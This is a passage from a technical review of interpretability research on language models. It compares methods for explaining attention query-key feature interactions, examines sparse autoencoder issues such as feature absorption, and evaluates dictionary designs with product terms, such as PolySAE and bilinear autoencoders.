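| **Query: current word is "Aunt"** | 3 | 0 |
| **Query: a name comes next** | 0 | 2 |

Both query features are active at the final "Aunt", and every active feature has a strength of 1. "Sally" has both key features, so its score is 3 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 5. "Bob" has only the second and scores 2, and "neighbor" has neither and scores 0. If these are the only three candidates, the softmax gives "Sally" 94.6 per cent of the attention, "Bob" 4.7 per cent and "neighbor" 0.6 per cent. Without the feature for "current word is 'Aunt'", the two names would each get 47 per cent.

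If the text also mentions Aunt Mary, "Mary" scores 5 too, and Sally's share falls to 49 per cent, although no term in Sally's score has changed. The expansion gives a position's score exactly, but the position's share of attention also depends on the scores of all the other positions. For the same reason, some large terms have no effect, because the softmax cancels out any amount that a query feature adds equally to every position's score.

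With 50 active features at each position, a single attention score has 2,500 terms, so the expansion is useful only if a few of them dominate. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) found that the coefficients were quite sparse, with one pair much stronger than any other. (A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers.) To try to limit the number of terms, the earlier paper *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* trained separate dictionaries for a head's queries and keys, then learned a mask to keep only the pairs that matter.

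### Query-key attributions

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied the expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained an SAE on the residual stream at each layer, calculated every term in a head's score for a chosen pair of positions, and sorted the terms by size. They included terms for the SAE's reconstruction error so that the total matched the real score.

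To add this information to an attribution graph, they also had to find out which heads carry each edge. That is difficult when the two features are several layers apart. With 30 heads per layer, information that crosses five layers can pass through any head or skip the heads at each layer, which gives 31⁵ routes, or about 29 million. Using SAE features at every layer breaks the route into single steps. Between adjacent layers, head $h$ contributes

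$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(\phi_t^\top W_{OV}^{h}\,\phi_s\big)\,A_h$$

to the edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$, where $W_{OV}^{h}$ is the matrix the head applies to the information it moves and $A_h$ is its attention weight between the two positions. The drawback is that edges through the MLP layers are no longer linear, as they are with transcoders, so they may describe only the prompt at hand. Kamath and colleagues accepted this because the alternatives they tried accumulated larger errors from layer to layer.

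In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt" combine two heuristics, one that favors any name and one that favors names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the heads compute attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. Earlier, other heads mark "Sally" as the word after "Aunt". Their attention scores came mainly from "first name" features on the query side and "title before a name" features on the key side.

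In a variant of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", two pairs of features interact at the second "Mary". A "Mary" feature interacts with a feature for the word after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. The cross terms between the two pairs are weak, as in the invented table above.

For the French prompt "Le contraire de 'petit' est", the model answers "grand". A small set of attention heads turns "small" features into "large" ones. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, the model began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

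### How does a model pick "B"?

Attribution graphs had also failed to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year World War II ended. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that a query-side feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question interacts with a key-side "correct answer" feature. The heads also tend, more weakly, to attend to correct answers in any context because of the constant term on the query side. Kamath and colleagues supported this account by weakening the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to A or C. They couldn't trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because reconstruction errors obscured the inputs from other positions.

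*"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that a "correct answer" feature can't be the whole mechanism. If a prompt lists the options before the question, the activations at each option can't contain information about which one is right. Three Llama 3 models, each tested on a different kind of question, still scored above 90 per cent with the options first, and nearly the same heads contributed directly to the answer in both orders. This is good evidence against a single "correct answer" mechanism in those models, but weaker evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same heads could also read different features when the order changes.

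Luger and colleagues found that one of Haiku's answer-selecting heads reads different features in different contexts. The head also helps with sentiment classification and dialogue, where it uses other pairs of features that follow the same pattern. The key side marks some content as relevant, and the query side indicates that the model is about to produce such content. These key features are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function, though they examined only a handful of examples and don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

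### Checking whether two things match

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of attention heads attends from the color to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score in the first group and lowers it in the second, while "red" and "banana" has the opposite effects. They had expected the model to work out the banana's color and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

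Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side, only where these heads read it, changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped check sums. For "18+5=23", a query feature for numbers at intervals of 5 interacted with the key feature for "5". Here too, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model first computed the sum. These are direct examples of the model using feature interactions to reach an answer, since neither the color nor the fruit alone determines it.

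### Beyond the chosen prompts

A pair of features can explain where a head attends in one prompt without predicting where it attends in others. Luger and colleagues studied a head that, among other things, links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three-digit ending, which suggests that the head would attend strongly for any year from 1000 to 1999. It did so only for 1000 to 1986.

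Another head attends to things that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. This happens because the head's query and key projections reverse the similarity between a country and its own cities. Their vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.17 in the residual stream but −0.47 after the projections, compared with 0.01 for a country and cities elsewhere.

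In ordinary text, the same head's attention can seem to make no sense. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a". The strongest pair was an Ivory Coast feature and a Zambian feature. An earlier head had copied the Zambian feature onto the "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Substituting other African countries gave a median of 0.27, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the original value.

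### Contrastive covariances

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, finds the relevant directions without an SAE. The researchers choose a property and collect query vectors $q$ with two kinds of key vectors $k$: keys that match the query in that property and keys that don't. Everything else should be the same on average. They then calculate

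$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}].$$

Suppose each query and key has two independent properties, each stored in one coordinate as 1 or −1. If only the first property differs between the two conditions, the averages are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&c\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&c\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

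where $c$ measures how often the second property happens to match. It cancels, leaving only the first property. For real heads, the researchers apply the singular value decomposition, which splits $\Delta C$ into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, ranked by strength. The number of pairs needed to capture 99 per cent of the matrix's squared size is their estimate of how many dimensions the property takes up.

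They tested the method on single heads trained to retrieve a label from one of 16 positions. Two hidden variables, known to the researchers, identified the right position. When the head had enough dimensions for both variables, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each. Swapping the coordinates of both variables between two keys moved all the attention from one position to the other, while swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less of it.

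When the variables needed more dimensions than the head had, they overlapped in superposition, and the method no longer recovered the right numbers. Even when the head had enough dimensions, the network represented each coordinate of a continuous variable as an independent feature. The method therefore finds the property a researcher looks for, which may not be a unit the network uses.

Some heads in Llama 3.1 8B attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Each of the five categories studied, such as fruits and animals, took up a single dimension. Swapping the coordinates in the combined five-dimensional subspace moved attention from items in one category to items in another, far more than the same swap in a random subspace did. Some attention stayed where it was, so the heads must also use something else.

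They also gave the model lists of nine objects in lettered boxes and asked which box held a particular object. Two of the binding mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had identified occupied separate subspaces. The pair's position in the list usually took up two or three dimensions, and the object's identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either part moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. The researchers repeated the swaps for categories and binding in Qwen 3 4B.

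Because a score is linear in the query, they could also split each score into a part from list position, a part from the object's identity and an unexplained remainder. One head seemed to rely more on identity, though the identity subspace also has more dimensions. The researchers didn't look for Gur-Arieh and colleagues' third mechanism, a pointer to the answer itself, so the remainder could include it.

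### Attention-causal communication

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, start from one case where an attention head attends from one token to another. They look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended there without what those components wrote to that subspace.

To get candidate subspaces, they apply the singular value decomposition to the head's own weights:

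$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top, \qquad x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_s = \sum_k (x_t\cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x_s).$$

This sum has at most $d$ terms, and *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) had reported that a few of them usually account for a given score. *Talking Heads* (2024) had used such directions to find channels between heads in GPT-2. One channel was a three-dimensional subspace that recorded the order of items in a list. When the list had too many items for this subspace, the model had trouble copying the right one.

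However, the directions need not be features. In the "Aunt" table, if the feature directions are at right angles, the decomposition recovers the two pairs exactly because their coefficients, 3 and 2, are different. If both coefficients were 2, it could just as well return directions that mix "Aunt" with "name".

Franco and Crovella avoided the softmax by using "relative attention", the score of one position minus the average score of the others. This makes attribution simple but can be misleading. In the example with "Sally", "Bob" and "neighbor", the relative attention for "Sally" is 5 − 1 = 4. If some component lowers the score of "neighbor" from 0 to −10, relative attention rises to 9, but the share of attention on "Sally" only rises from 94.6 to 95.3 per cent. The method would therefore give that component far more credit than its effect on attention justifies.

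Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) fix this with their successor method, ACC++, in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Each candidate in ACC++ is one component's output along one singular direction. The method ranks the candidates by their effect on the real attention weight, then removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this for earlier heads produces a circuit for the prompt.

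Franco and colleagues tested it on unfinished sentences in which two named people go somewhere and one then gives something away, so the model should continue with the other person's name. In Gemma-2 2B, the average number of edges fell from 7,086 with the original method to 215, and in GPT-2 small it fell from 639 to 154. Most signals used a single singular direction, and removing groups of signals often affected task performance while hardly changing the residual stream.

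Part of the reduction comes from the stopping rule. If the threshold in the "Aunt" example is 50 per cent, the search ends after removing "current word is 'Aunt'". The circuit would therefore omit "a name comes next", although that feature supplies 2 of Sally's 5 points. ACC++ finds a set of signals whose removal makes the attention fail, which can be much smaller than the set that contributes to it.

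Even so, the signals helped to explain why GPT-2's circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the sentence named the recipient first or second. When the recipient came second, four heads marked that name with a signal that an automated labeler described as "second item in a parallel pair", and a later head used this signal to find the recipient. When the recipient came first, that later head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. In a multilingual model, translated prompts shared many components but often used different signals. The circuits were more alike for more closely related languages, though this comparison covered only six language pairs.

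The evidence for the labels is weaker. In 63 per cent of cases in GPT-2 small, a judge model accepted the label significantly more often for text that strongly activated the signal than for random text. In Gemma-2 2B, it did so in only 31 per cent of cases. Franco and colleagues note that this test separates signal from noise but doesn't establish that a label is good.

### Which method explains more?

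| | Query-key attributions | Contrastive covariances | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | An SAE at every layer | None | None |
| **Choices needed** | A prompt to study | A property and matched examples | A prompt and an attention threshold |
| **Causal test** | Steer features inside chosen heads | Swap parts of two keys | Remove signals until attention drops |
| **Coverage** | All feature pairs, plus an error term | Only the chosen property | Signals needed to reach the threshold |

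Contrastive covariances have the cleanest causal evidence, because the researchers tested the subspaces on new prompts and compared them with random subspaces. The steering experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku go further by tracing the effect through to the model's answer, but they cover only a few selected prompts. For ACC++, the fall in attention is weak evidence on its own, because the algorithm keeps removing signals until attention falls. The effects on task performance are a more independent test.

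Query-key attributions have the widest coverage and are the only one of the three methods that can identify both the query and key features in an unexpected pair, such as Ivory Coast and Zambia. They also require the most computation, and researchers still have to look for competition between positions by hand. ACC++ includes that competition automatically, but it doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to produce a signal. The three methods have been applied to different models, so their results don't show which would best explain the same head.

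### Behavior spread over several heads

All three methods explain attention one head at a time. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that the head is the right unit. They split the weight matrices of a small language model into simple pieces, trained so that only a few are necessary on any input. In the attention layers, these pieces typically spanned several heads. One query piece, active on forms of "to be", interacted with two key pieces. Together with one of them, it detected "it" followed by a form of "to be".

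Luger and colleagues suspect that large models also spread some attention features over several heads, but in May 2026 they knew of no confirmed case of a behavior that can be understood only by looking at the heads together. The pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found don't settle the question, because a piece that spans several heads might do the same understandable job in each. The opposite problem, in which one head does several jobs, is better documented. The head that links the parts of a year also links the parts of long words and connects line breaks, and nobody has yet split it into three simpler heads that together reproduce its output.

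Heads can also compensate for one another. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3 to 10 per cent of its heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to. If so, removing both heads would have a large effect even though removing either alone would have little, and a list of the feature pairs behind the original attention pattern would not include the backup head.

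## Should a dictionary of features include their combinations?

Attribution graphs and query-key attributions both start from a dictionary of features, and the choice of dictionary determines what can appear as an interaction. If an SAE has one feature for "Starbucks", a graph shows that feature acting alone. If it has only "star" and "coffee", Koromilas and colleagues object that the sum of the two can't single out the company. An additive dictionary has one drawback or the other. Two recent designs, PolySAE and the bilinear autoencoder, are meant to avoid both by including products in the dictionary.

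### Why SAEs store combinations

SAEs often learn features for combinations even when the network has no separate feature for them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE with six features, one for each color and each shape, can describe a blue square using two of them. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each colored shape, and describe the blue square using one. The sparsity penalty favors the larger dictionary even if the network only adds a color to a shape.

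A dictionary entry for a combined feature such as "blue square" is redundant if its direction is just the sum of the directions for "blue" and "square". An entry for "Starbucks" would be worth having if its direction had a part that came from neither the "star" direction nor the "coffee" direction. That part is the four-term interaction applied to activation vectors.

Larger dictionaries also split features. A feature for mathematics in a small sparse autoencoder may become separate features for algebra and geometry in a larger one. This does little harm as long as researchers can recognize the resulting features.

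### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, built artificial activations from four orthogonal features and trained an SAE with four entries on them. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made the second feature occur only alongside the first, as the word "short" occurs only alongside the property "starts with S". The SAE's first entry fired for the first feature only when the second was absent, and the direction of its second entry was a mix of both features' directions.

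The sparsity penalty explains why. Describing "short" with two unit-length directions takes a strength of 1 for each, or 2 in total. A single direction halfway between them rebuilds the vector exactly with a strength of only √2, about 1.41. But the first entry now means "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'". The SAE's training created this interaction, because the original features only added.

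The same thing happens in real models. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found an SAE feature that fires on words starting with S. It had an F1 score of 0.81, where F1 accounts for both misses and false alarms and 1 is perfect. The feature doesn't fire on "short", but a feature for that word does. The "short" feature's component along the "starts with S" direction is only about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers took out that small component, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect.

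Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs, so training a bigger dictionary may not fix it. Absorption can also distort a circuit diagram, which would show "short" taking a different route from other S-words even if the network processes them all the same way.

### Is there a basic set of features?

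Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, their term for a unique and complete set of features, none of which can be broken down further.

To test for completeness, they inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the feature duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented. Many features were new. For instance, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features had one for "make sure" that had no counterpart in an SAE with 768. Their largest SAE had 98,304 features, and the last doubling in size still reduced the error from 1.21 to 1.14.

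One way to test whether features break down is to train a second SAE on the dictionary of the first. One such meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and represented each of 49,152 feature directions with about four of them. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time. The entries also resembled the features of ordinary SAEs of about the same size.

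These breakdowns are sums, so they support the idea that many entries in a large dictionary are partly redundant. But they explain only 55 per cent of the variance in the feature directions. The remaining variance could come from interaction, detail specific to Einstein, or the limits of a small second dictionary. Some components also look more like associations than parts of a meaning. For example, the feature for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

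Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and that researchers should choose one to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, but even fixing the size would not give a unique dictionary, because two SAEs of the same size learn different sets of features when trained from different starting points.

### Features with more than one dimension

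Part of the disagreement may arise because some features aren't single directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature needs several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if a rotation and shift can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Location might split into latitude and longitude, which could be independent. Dog breed splits into one feature per breed, and these are never active together. The circle of weekdays can't be split in either way, because its two coordinates are a cosine and a sine, so knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, however the axes are rotated.

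To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE features with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shape. They found circles for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. Interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that the models use these circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

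A circle is additive in the sense that its two coordinates simply add up to a point, but using it can require interactions. One way to find the day three days after Tuesday is to add two angles:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Each term on the right is a product. Small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic are known to use such a "clock" algorithm.

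In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (a manifold is a smooth curve or surface), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found similar curves in Llama 3.1 8B for age, temperature and color. When they moved an activation gradually from the center of the "Wednesday" examples to the center of the "Thursday" ones, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

An SAE can represent a curve with a few directions that span it and are active everywhere on it, or it can tile the curve with features that each cover one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix the two messily, with many redundant features, some selective and some not. Because many different tilings fit the same curve, two training runs can learn completely different features and still describe the same curve. This would also help explain why steering with a single feature often works badly, since it pushes the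 activation off the curve instead of along it.

To regroup the pieces, they looked for SAE features that tend to fire together or to exclude one another. Neither pattern is itself an interaction. For example, features for Monday and Tuesday may exclude each other only because they are pieces of one circle.

### Products in the decoder

PolySAE keeps the encoder of an ordinary SAE, so each feature strength $z_i$ still comes from projecting the activation onto a direction. The decoder adds terms for pairs and triples of features:

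$$\hat x = b + \sum_i z_i\, a_i + \lambda_2\sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + \lambda_3\sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, c_{ijk}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the usual direction for feature $i$, while $b_{ij}$ and $c_{ijk}$ are extra directions for combinations. When "star" and "coffee" are both active, the decoder can add a direction that neither feature adds alone. The learned numbers $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set the overall weight of the extra terms. If both are zero, the model is an ordinary SAE.

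Learning a separate direction for every combination of features would require far too many parameters. The 16,384 features that Koromilas and colleagues used form about 134 million pairs. Each direction in GPT-2 small has 768 entries, so the pairs alone would require about 103 billion parameters, compared with 25 million for the whole ordinary SAE. The triples would require over 500 trillion.

PolySAE instead gives each feature a short list of numbers $u_i$, with 64 entries in GPT-2, and computes the direction for a pair as

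$$b_{ij} = C\,(u_i * u_j),$$

where $*$ multiplies the lists entry by entry and the matrix $C$ turns the result into a full-length vector. With lists of only two invented numbers, (0.5, 0) for "star" and (0.2, 0.6) for "coffee", the product is (0.1, 0), so the pair uses only the first of the two shared directions. Triples work the same way with three lists. The lists are also part of a longer list that determines the feature's ordinary direction, so they add nothing to the parameter count. The whole extension costs GPT-2's SAE about 3 per cent more parameters, as much as 450 extra ordinary features would.

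This saving depends on a strong assumption, that the interaction directions of all 134 million pairs fit in the same 64 dimensions. Using more dimensions didn't improve reconstruction in GPT-2, which suggests that this limit isn't what holds the method back.

The double sum also includes the terms where $i$ and $j$ are the same feature, which are squares. With these terms, a single feature's contribution can vary nonlinearly with its strength, without any interaction between features. The published ablations don't separate the effect of the squares from that of pairs of different features.

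### What do the probing gains mean?

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs in four language models, using three rules for choosing which features stay active. The main test measured how well the single best feature could classify texts, for example by language, topic or sentiment. PolySAE's F1 was higher in all 12 comparisons, by about 8 points on average.

The gains vary widely around the average. The paper also reports how much each score rises when the classifier can use five features instead of one. The second column below is the original score plus that increase.

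| Model | PolySAE's lead with one feature | With five features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.3 | 0.3 |

With one feature, PolySAE's lead over ordinary SAEs shrinks steadily as the models get larger. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but a shrinking lead is a bad sign for a method meant for much larger models. The lead also depends on the choice of baseline. Ordinary SAEs did best under the TopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of features per token. When both methods use TopK and five features, PolySAE leads by 0.8 points on average but trails by 7 points in Gemma.

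An ordinary SAE often has the relevant information but spreads it over several features. Concentrating it in one feature helps anyone who wants to label features. The products provide this benefit only indirectly, because the classifier uses just the feature strengths from the linear encoder, not the interaction terms.

Reconstruction is a more direct test. If activations contained components that grow with the product of two feature strengths, PolySAE's extra terms should reduce the reconstruction error. PolySAE could always match an ordinary SAE by setting those terms to zero, but its error was slightly higher in 7 of the 12 comparisons, equal in 2 and lower in 3. The differences were small and barely affected the model's predictions, so they aren't a reason to avoid PolySAE. But the results provide little evidence of interactions that an additive decoder misses.

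It is unclear whether the probing gains would hold against larger ordinary SAEs. Koromilas and colleagues found an advantage across dictionaries of about 2,000 to 16,000 features, but did not test sizes near Leask and colleagues' 98,304. A wider SAE would have room for "Starbucks" and thousands of other combinations. It might still do badly on the one-feature test, since absorption gets worse with width, so a fair comparison would need both wider dictionaries and several features per classifier. It would also need a more basic control that is missing so far, the same factored decoder trained with the products switched off from the start.

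### Are the learned interactions real?

PolySAE's interaction strengths barely correlate with how often features occur together (0.06, against 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE features), which rules out the possibility that PolySAE merely memorized common pairs. But random numbers would also have a correlation near zero, so other evidence is needed to show that the interactions are meaningful. The high correlation for covariance is expected, because covariance is itself calculated from how features occur together.

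Some examples are appealing, such as a feature for "administration" that pairs with one for the ending "-ers" on the word "administrators", or "genetic" pairing with "mod" in "genetically-modified". Koromilas and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini score 70,000 of the stronger pairs on how well their contexts matched the combined concept, and about 12 per cent scored above 0.9. They did not compare these with weakly interacting pairs, which is a serious gap because GPT-4o-mini was given only texts in which both features were active. A passage that activates both "Canada" and "oil" will probably be about Canadian oil, whatever the decoder's weights are.

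"Starbucks" is an odd choice for the main example. The company is named after the first mate in *Moby-Dick*, so a network can represent it without the concept of a star. The "star" feature may be active just because of the spelling.

The steering test used 27 feature combinations with 12 prompts each. For a pair such as "Canada" and "oil", the researchers added the two feature directions to GPT-2's residual stream and checked how highly the model ranked a target word. Prompted to name a controversial cross-border pipeline, GPT-2 continued with Keystone XL when steered with PolySAE's directions, the Trans Mountain pipeline when steered with an ordinary SAE's, and the Trans-Pacific Partnership without steering. PolySAE's directions improved the target's rank in 230 of 324 cases and worsened it in 3. They outperformed the ordinary SAE's directions on 21 of the 27 combinations.

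However, the vector added was $a_i + a_j$, the sum of two ordinary directions, without the interaction direction $b_{ij}$. The test shows that PolySAE learned better single features for these concepts. If anything, it also shows how much addition can do, since a sum was enough to produce "Keystone". Adding $b_{ij}$ by itself would have tested the paper's claim that the learned interaction directions steer the model.

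### Rebuilding products of activations

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, change what the autoencoder has to rebuild. Instead of the activation vector $x$, the target is the matrix $X = xx^\top$, which contains the product of every pair of entries. PolySAE multiplies learned features together. A bilinear autoencoder multiplies the raw entries of the activation and learns features of the products. Each feature is a symmetric matrix $W_i$ with strength

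$$z_i = x^\top W_i\, x,$$

and the reconstruction is $\hat X = \sum_i z_i W_i$, so the same matrices serve as encoder and decoder.

For an activation with 1,024 entries, $X$ has over a million. Training never has to write it out, because the squared error expands to

$$\lVert \hat X - X\rVert^2 = \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j \langle W_i, W_j\rangle - 2\sum_i z_i^2 + \lVert x\rVert^4,$$

where $\langle W_i, W_j\rangle$ multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds them up. The middle term is simple because $\langle W_i, X\rangle$ is just $z_i$.

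Dooms and colleagues compare three hypotheses about the matrices. The quadratic hypothesis is that a sparse sum of symmetric matrices of any kind can describe $X$. The atomic hypothesis requires each matrix to have the form $w_iw_i^\top$, so that the feature's strength is a squared projection, $(w_i\cdot x)^2$. The composite hypothesis, which lies between the two, is that each matrix is a weighted sum of a few atoms from a shared pool. In the experiments, each composite used about 16 of the 16,384 atoms on average.

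The shapes come from adding and subtracting squared readings. The sum of two linear readings, $w_1\cdot x + w_2\cdot x$, is also linear, so a threshold on it is still a flat boundary. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the readings along two directions at right angles. The points where a positively weighted sum of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ has a fixed positive value form an ellipse, and those where $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ has a fixed nonzero value form a hyperbola. With more directions, these become ellipsoids and hyperboloids. If each reading is 0 or 1, a threshold of 1.5 on $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ picks out inputs where both are 1, and a threshold of 0.5 on $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ picks out inputs where only the first is 1.

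The four-term formula gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the sum of squares, so the two readings don't interact in that sum, and the AND comes entirely from the threshold. The product $x_1x_2$ consists entirely of interaction. It is also a difference of two squares, as in a bilinear MLP, and its level curves are hyperbolas turned by 45 degrees. A composite feature can therefore represent a real interaction, but a curved shape alone doesn't prove this.

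Bilinear autoencoders, like bilinear MLPs without biases, produce the same output for an input and its negative. Dooms and colleagues present this as an advantage when a direction and its opposite encode a single concept. But in the toy networks of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, opposite directions represented two different features, which an atomic feature would merge.

### Years, drugs and "for example"

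In Qwen 3.5 0.8B, the quadratic version had the lowest reconstruction error in the layers tested, followed by the composite version and then the atomic one. This order is expected whatever the network's geometry, because each hypothesis allows everything the stricter one does and more. The bilinear autoencoders also beat an ordinary SAE in most layers, after a correction for the different target. But that SAE could use only 32 features at a time, while the bilinear autoencoders had no such cap. The training runs were also short, at about 8 million tokens, compared with 300 million for Leask and colleagues' SAEs.

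Five dimensions capture most of the composite features well. The unrestricted quadratic features spread over far more dimensions, and Dooms and colleagues infer that low-dimensional structure doesn't emerge unless the design requires it. The simple shapes of the composite features therefore result partly from the restriction.

Some composite features are still informative. One responds to specific years. Another responds to mentions of the United States, with small clusters around each token of "U.S.". A third places the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. A fourth is positive for the "for" in "for example" and "for instance" and negative for other uses of "for". An ordinary SAE could cover the same points with several features, but the grouping would be lost. The researchers picked these examples by hand, though they also show a small random sample, in which some features are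 mainly linear and others form clusters.

Individual features remain unstable even in bilinear autoencoders. Between autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training favored sparsity, 15 to 50 per cent of the individual features agreed. The overall space that the features covered agreed by more than 90 per cent when the sparsity levels were similar. Because 8,192 features can cover less than 2 per cent of the dimensions of $X$, this agreement isn't trivial. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite the same pattern in ordinary SAEs, where subspaces recur from run to run but single features may not. Richer features haven't made the dictionary unique, and the space they cover may be a better unit than any single feature.

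### Does the network compute the product?

Hu and colleagues insist on distinguishing information that one can find in a network from information that its later steps use. By that standard, the circle of weekdays is well supported, because changing it changes the model's answers. The bilinear features don't have such support yet, because Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests to future work. These tests will be harder than with an SAE because $\hat X$ is generally not the square of any one activation vector, so it doesn't provide a vector to put straight back into the model. PolySAE's steering test covered only the additive part. Both sets of results also appear to come only from the teams that designed the methods.

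Even a successful causal test would not settle how a dictionary should describe a combination. Suppose an MLP layer detects "star" together with "coffee" and writes a new direction for Starbucks into the residual stream. In the next layer's activations, a dictionary could describe this direction as a product of two features or as a single "Starbucks" feature. If the product is right, doubling the strength of the "coffee" feature should double the strength of the new direction, which should not happen if the network simply switches that direction on. Researchers could measure this across many texts, and the answer might well vary from one combination to another.

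Neither entry would show how the network made the combination, since both describe activations after the MLP layer. To find out, one would have to remove "star" or "coffee" before that layer and see whether the new direction disappears after it. An ordinary dictionary on each side of the layer is enough for that experiment, though a separate "Starbucks" feature in the second dictionary would make the result easier to interpret.

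## How well do the effects of single features add up?

Researchers usually study features one at a time, whichever dictionary they choose, by removing one and recording what changes. If the effects add, these records are enough to predict what happens when several features change together. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues tested this by removing SAE features in many combinations.

### Removing features in combination

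For each prompt, they took the activation at one layer and one token position and found the 16 SAE features with the highest strengths there. Let $z_i$ be the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ its direction, and $S$ the set of features to keep. They replaced the activation $h$ with

$$h(S) = h - \sum_{i \notin S} z_i d_i$$

and let the rest of the model run as usual. Weaker features stayed in place, and so did the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, so keeping all 16 features gives back the original activation exactly.

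Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of them for each prompt and measured the output $g(S)$ for each one, in most tasks as the logit of a correct answer minus that of a wrong one. They used 256 subsets to fit an additive formula,

$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\theta_i,$$

and the other 128 to test it. A second formula also had a term for each of the 120 pairs of features.

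The main experiments used Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six tasks: copying a repeated name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun in a biography, recalling facts from the CounterFact dataset, working out which of two people receives something (indirect object identification), and making a greater-than comparison.

### The additivity residual

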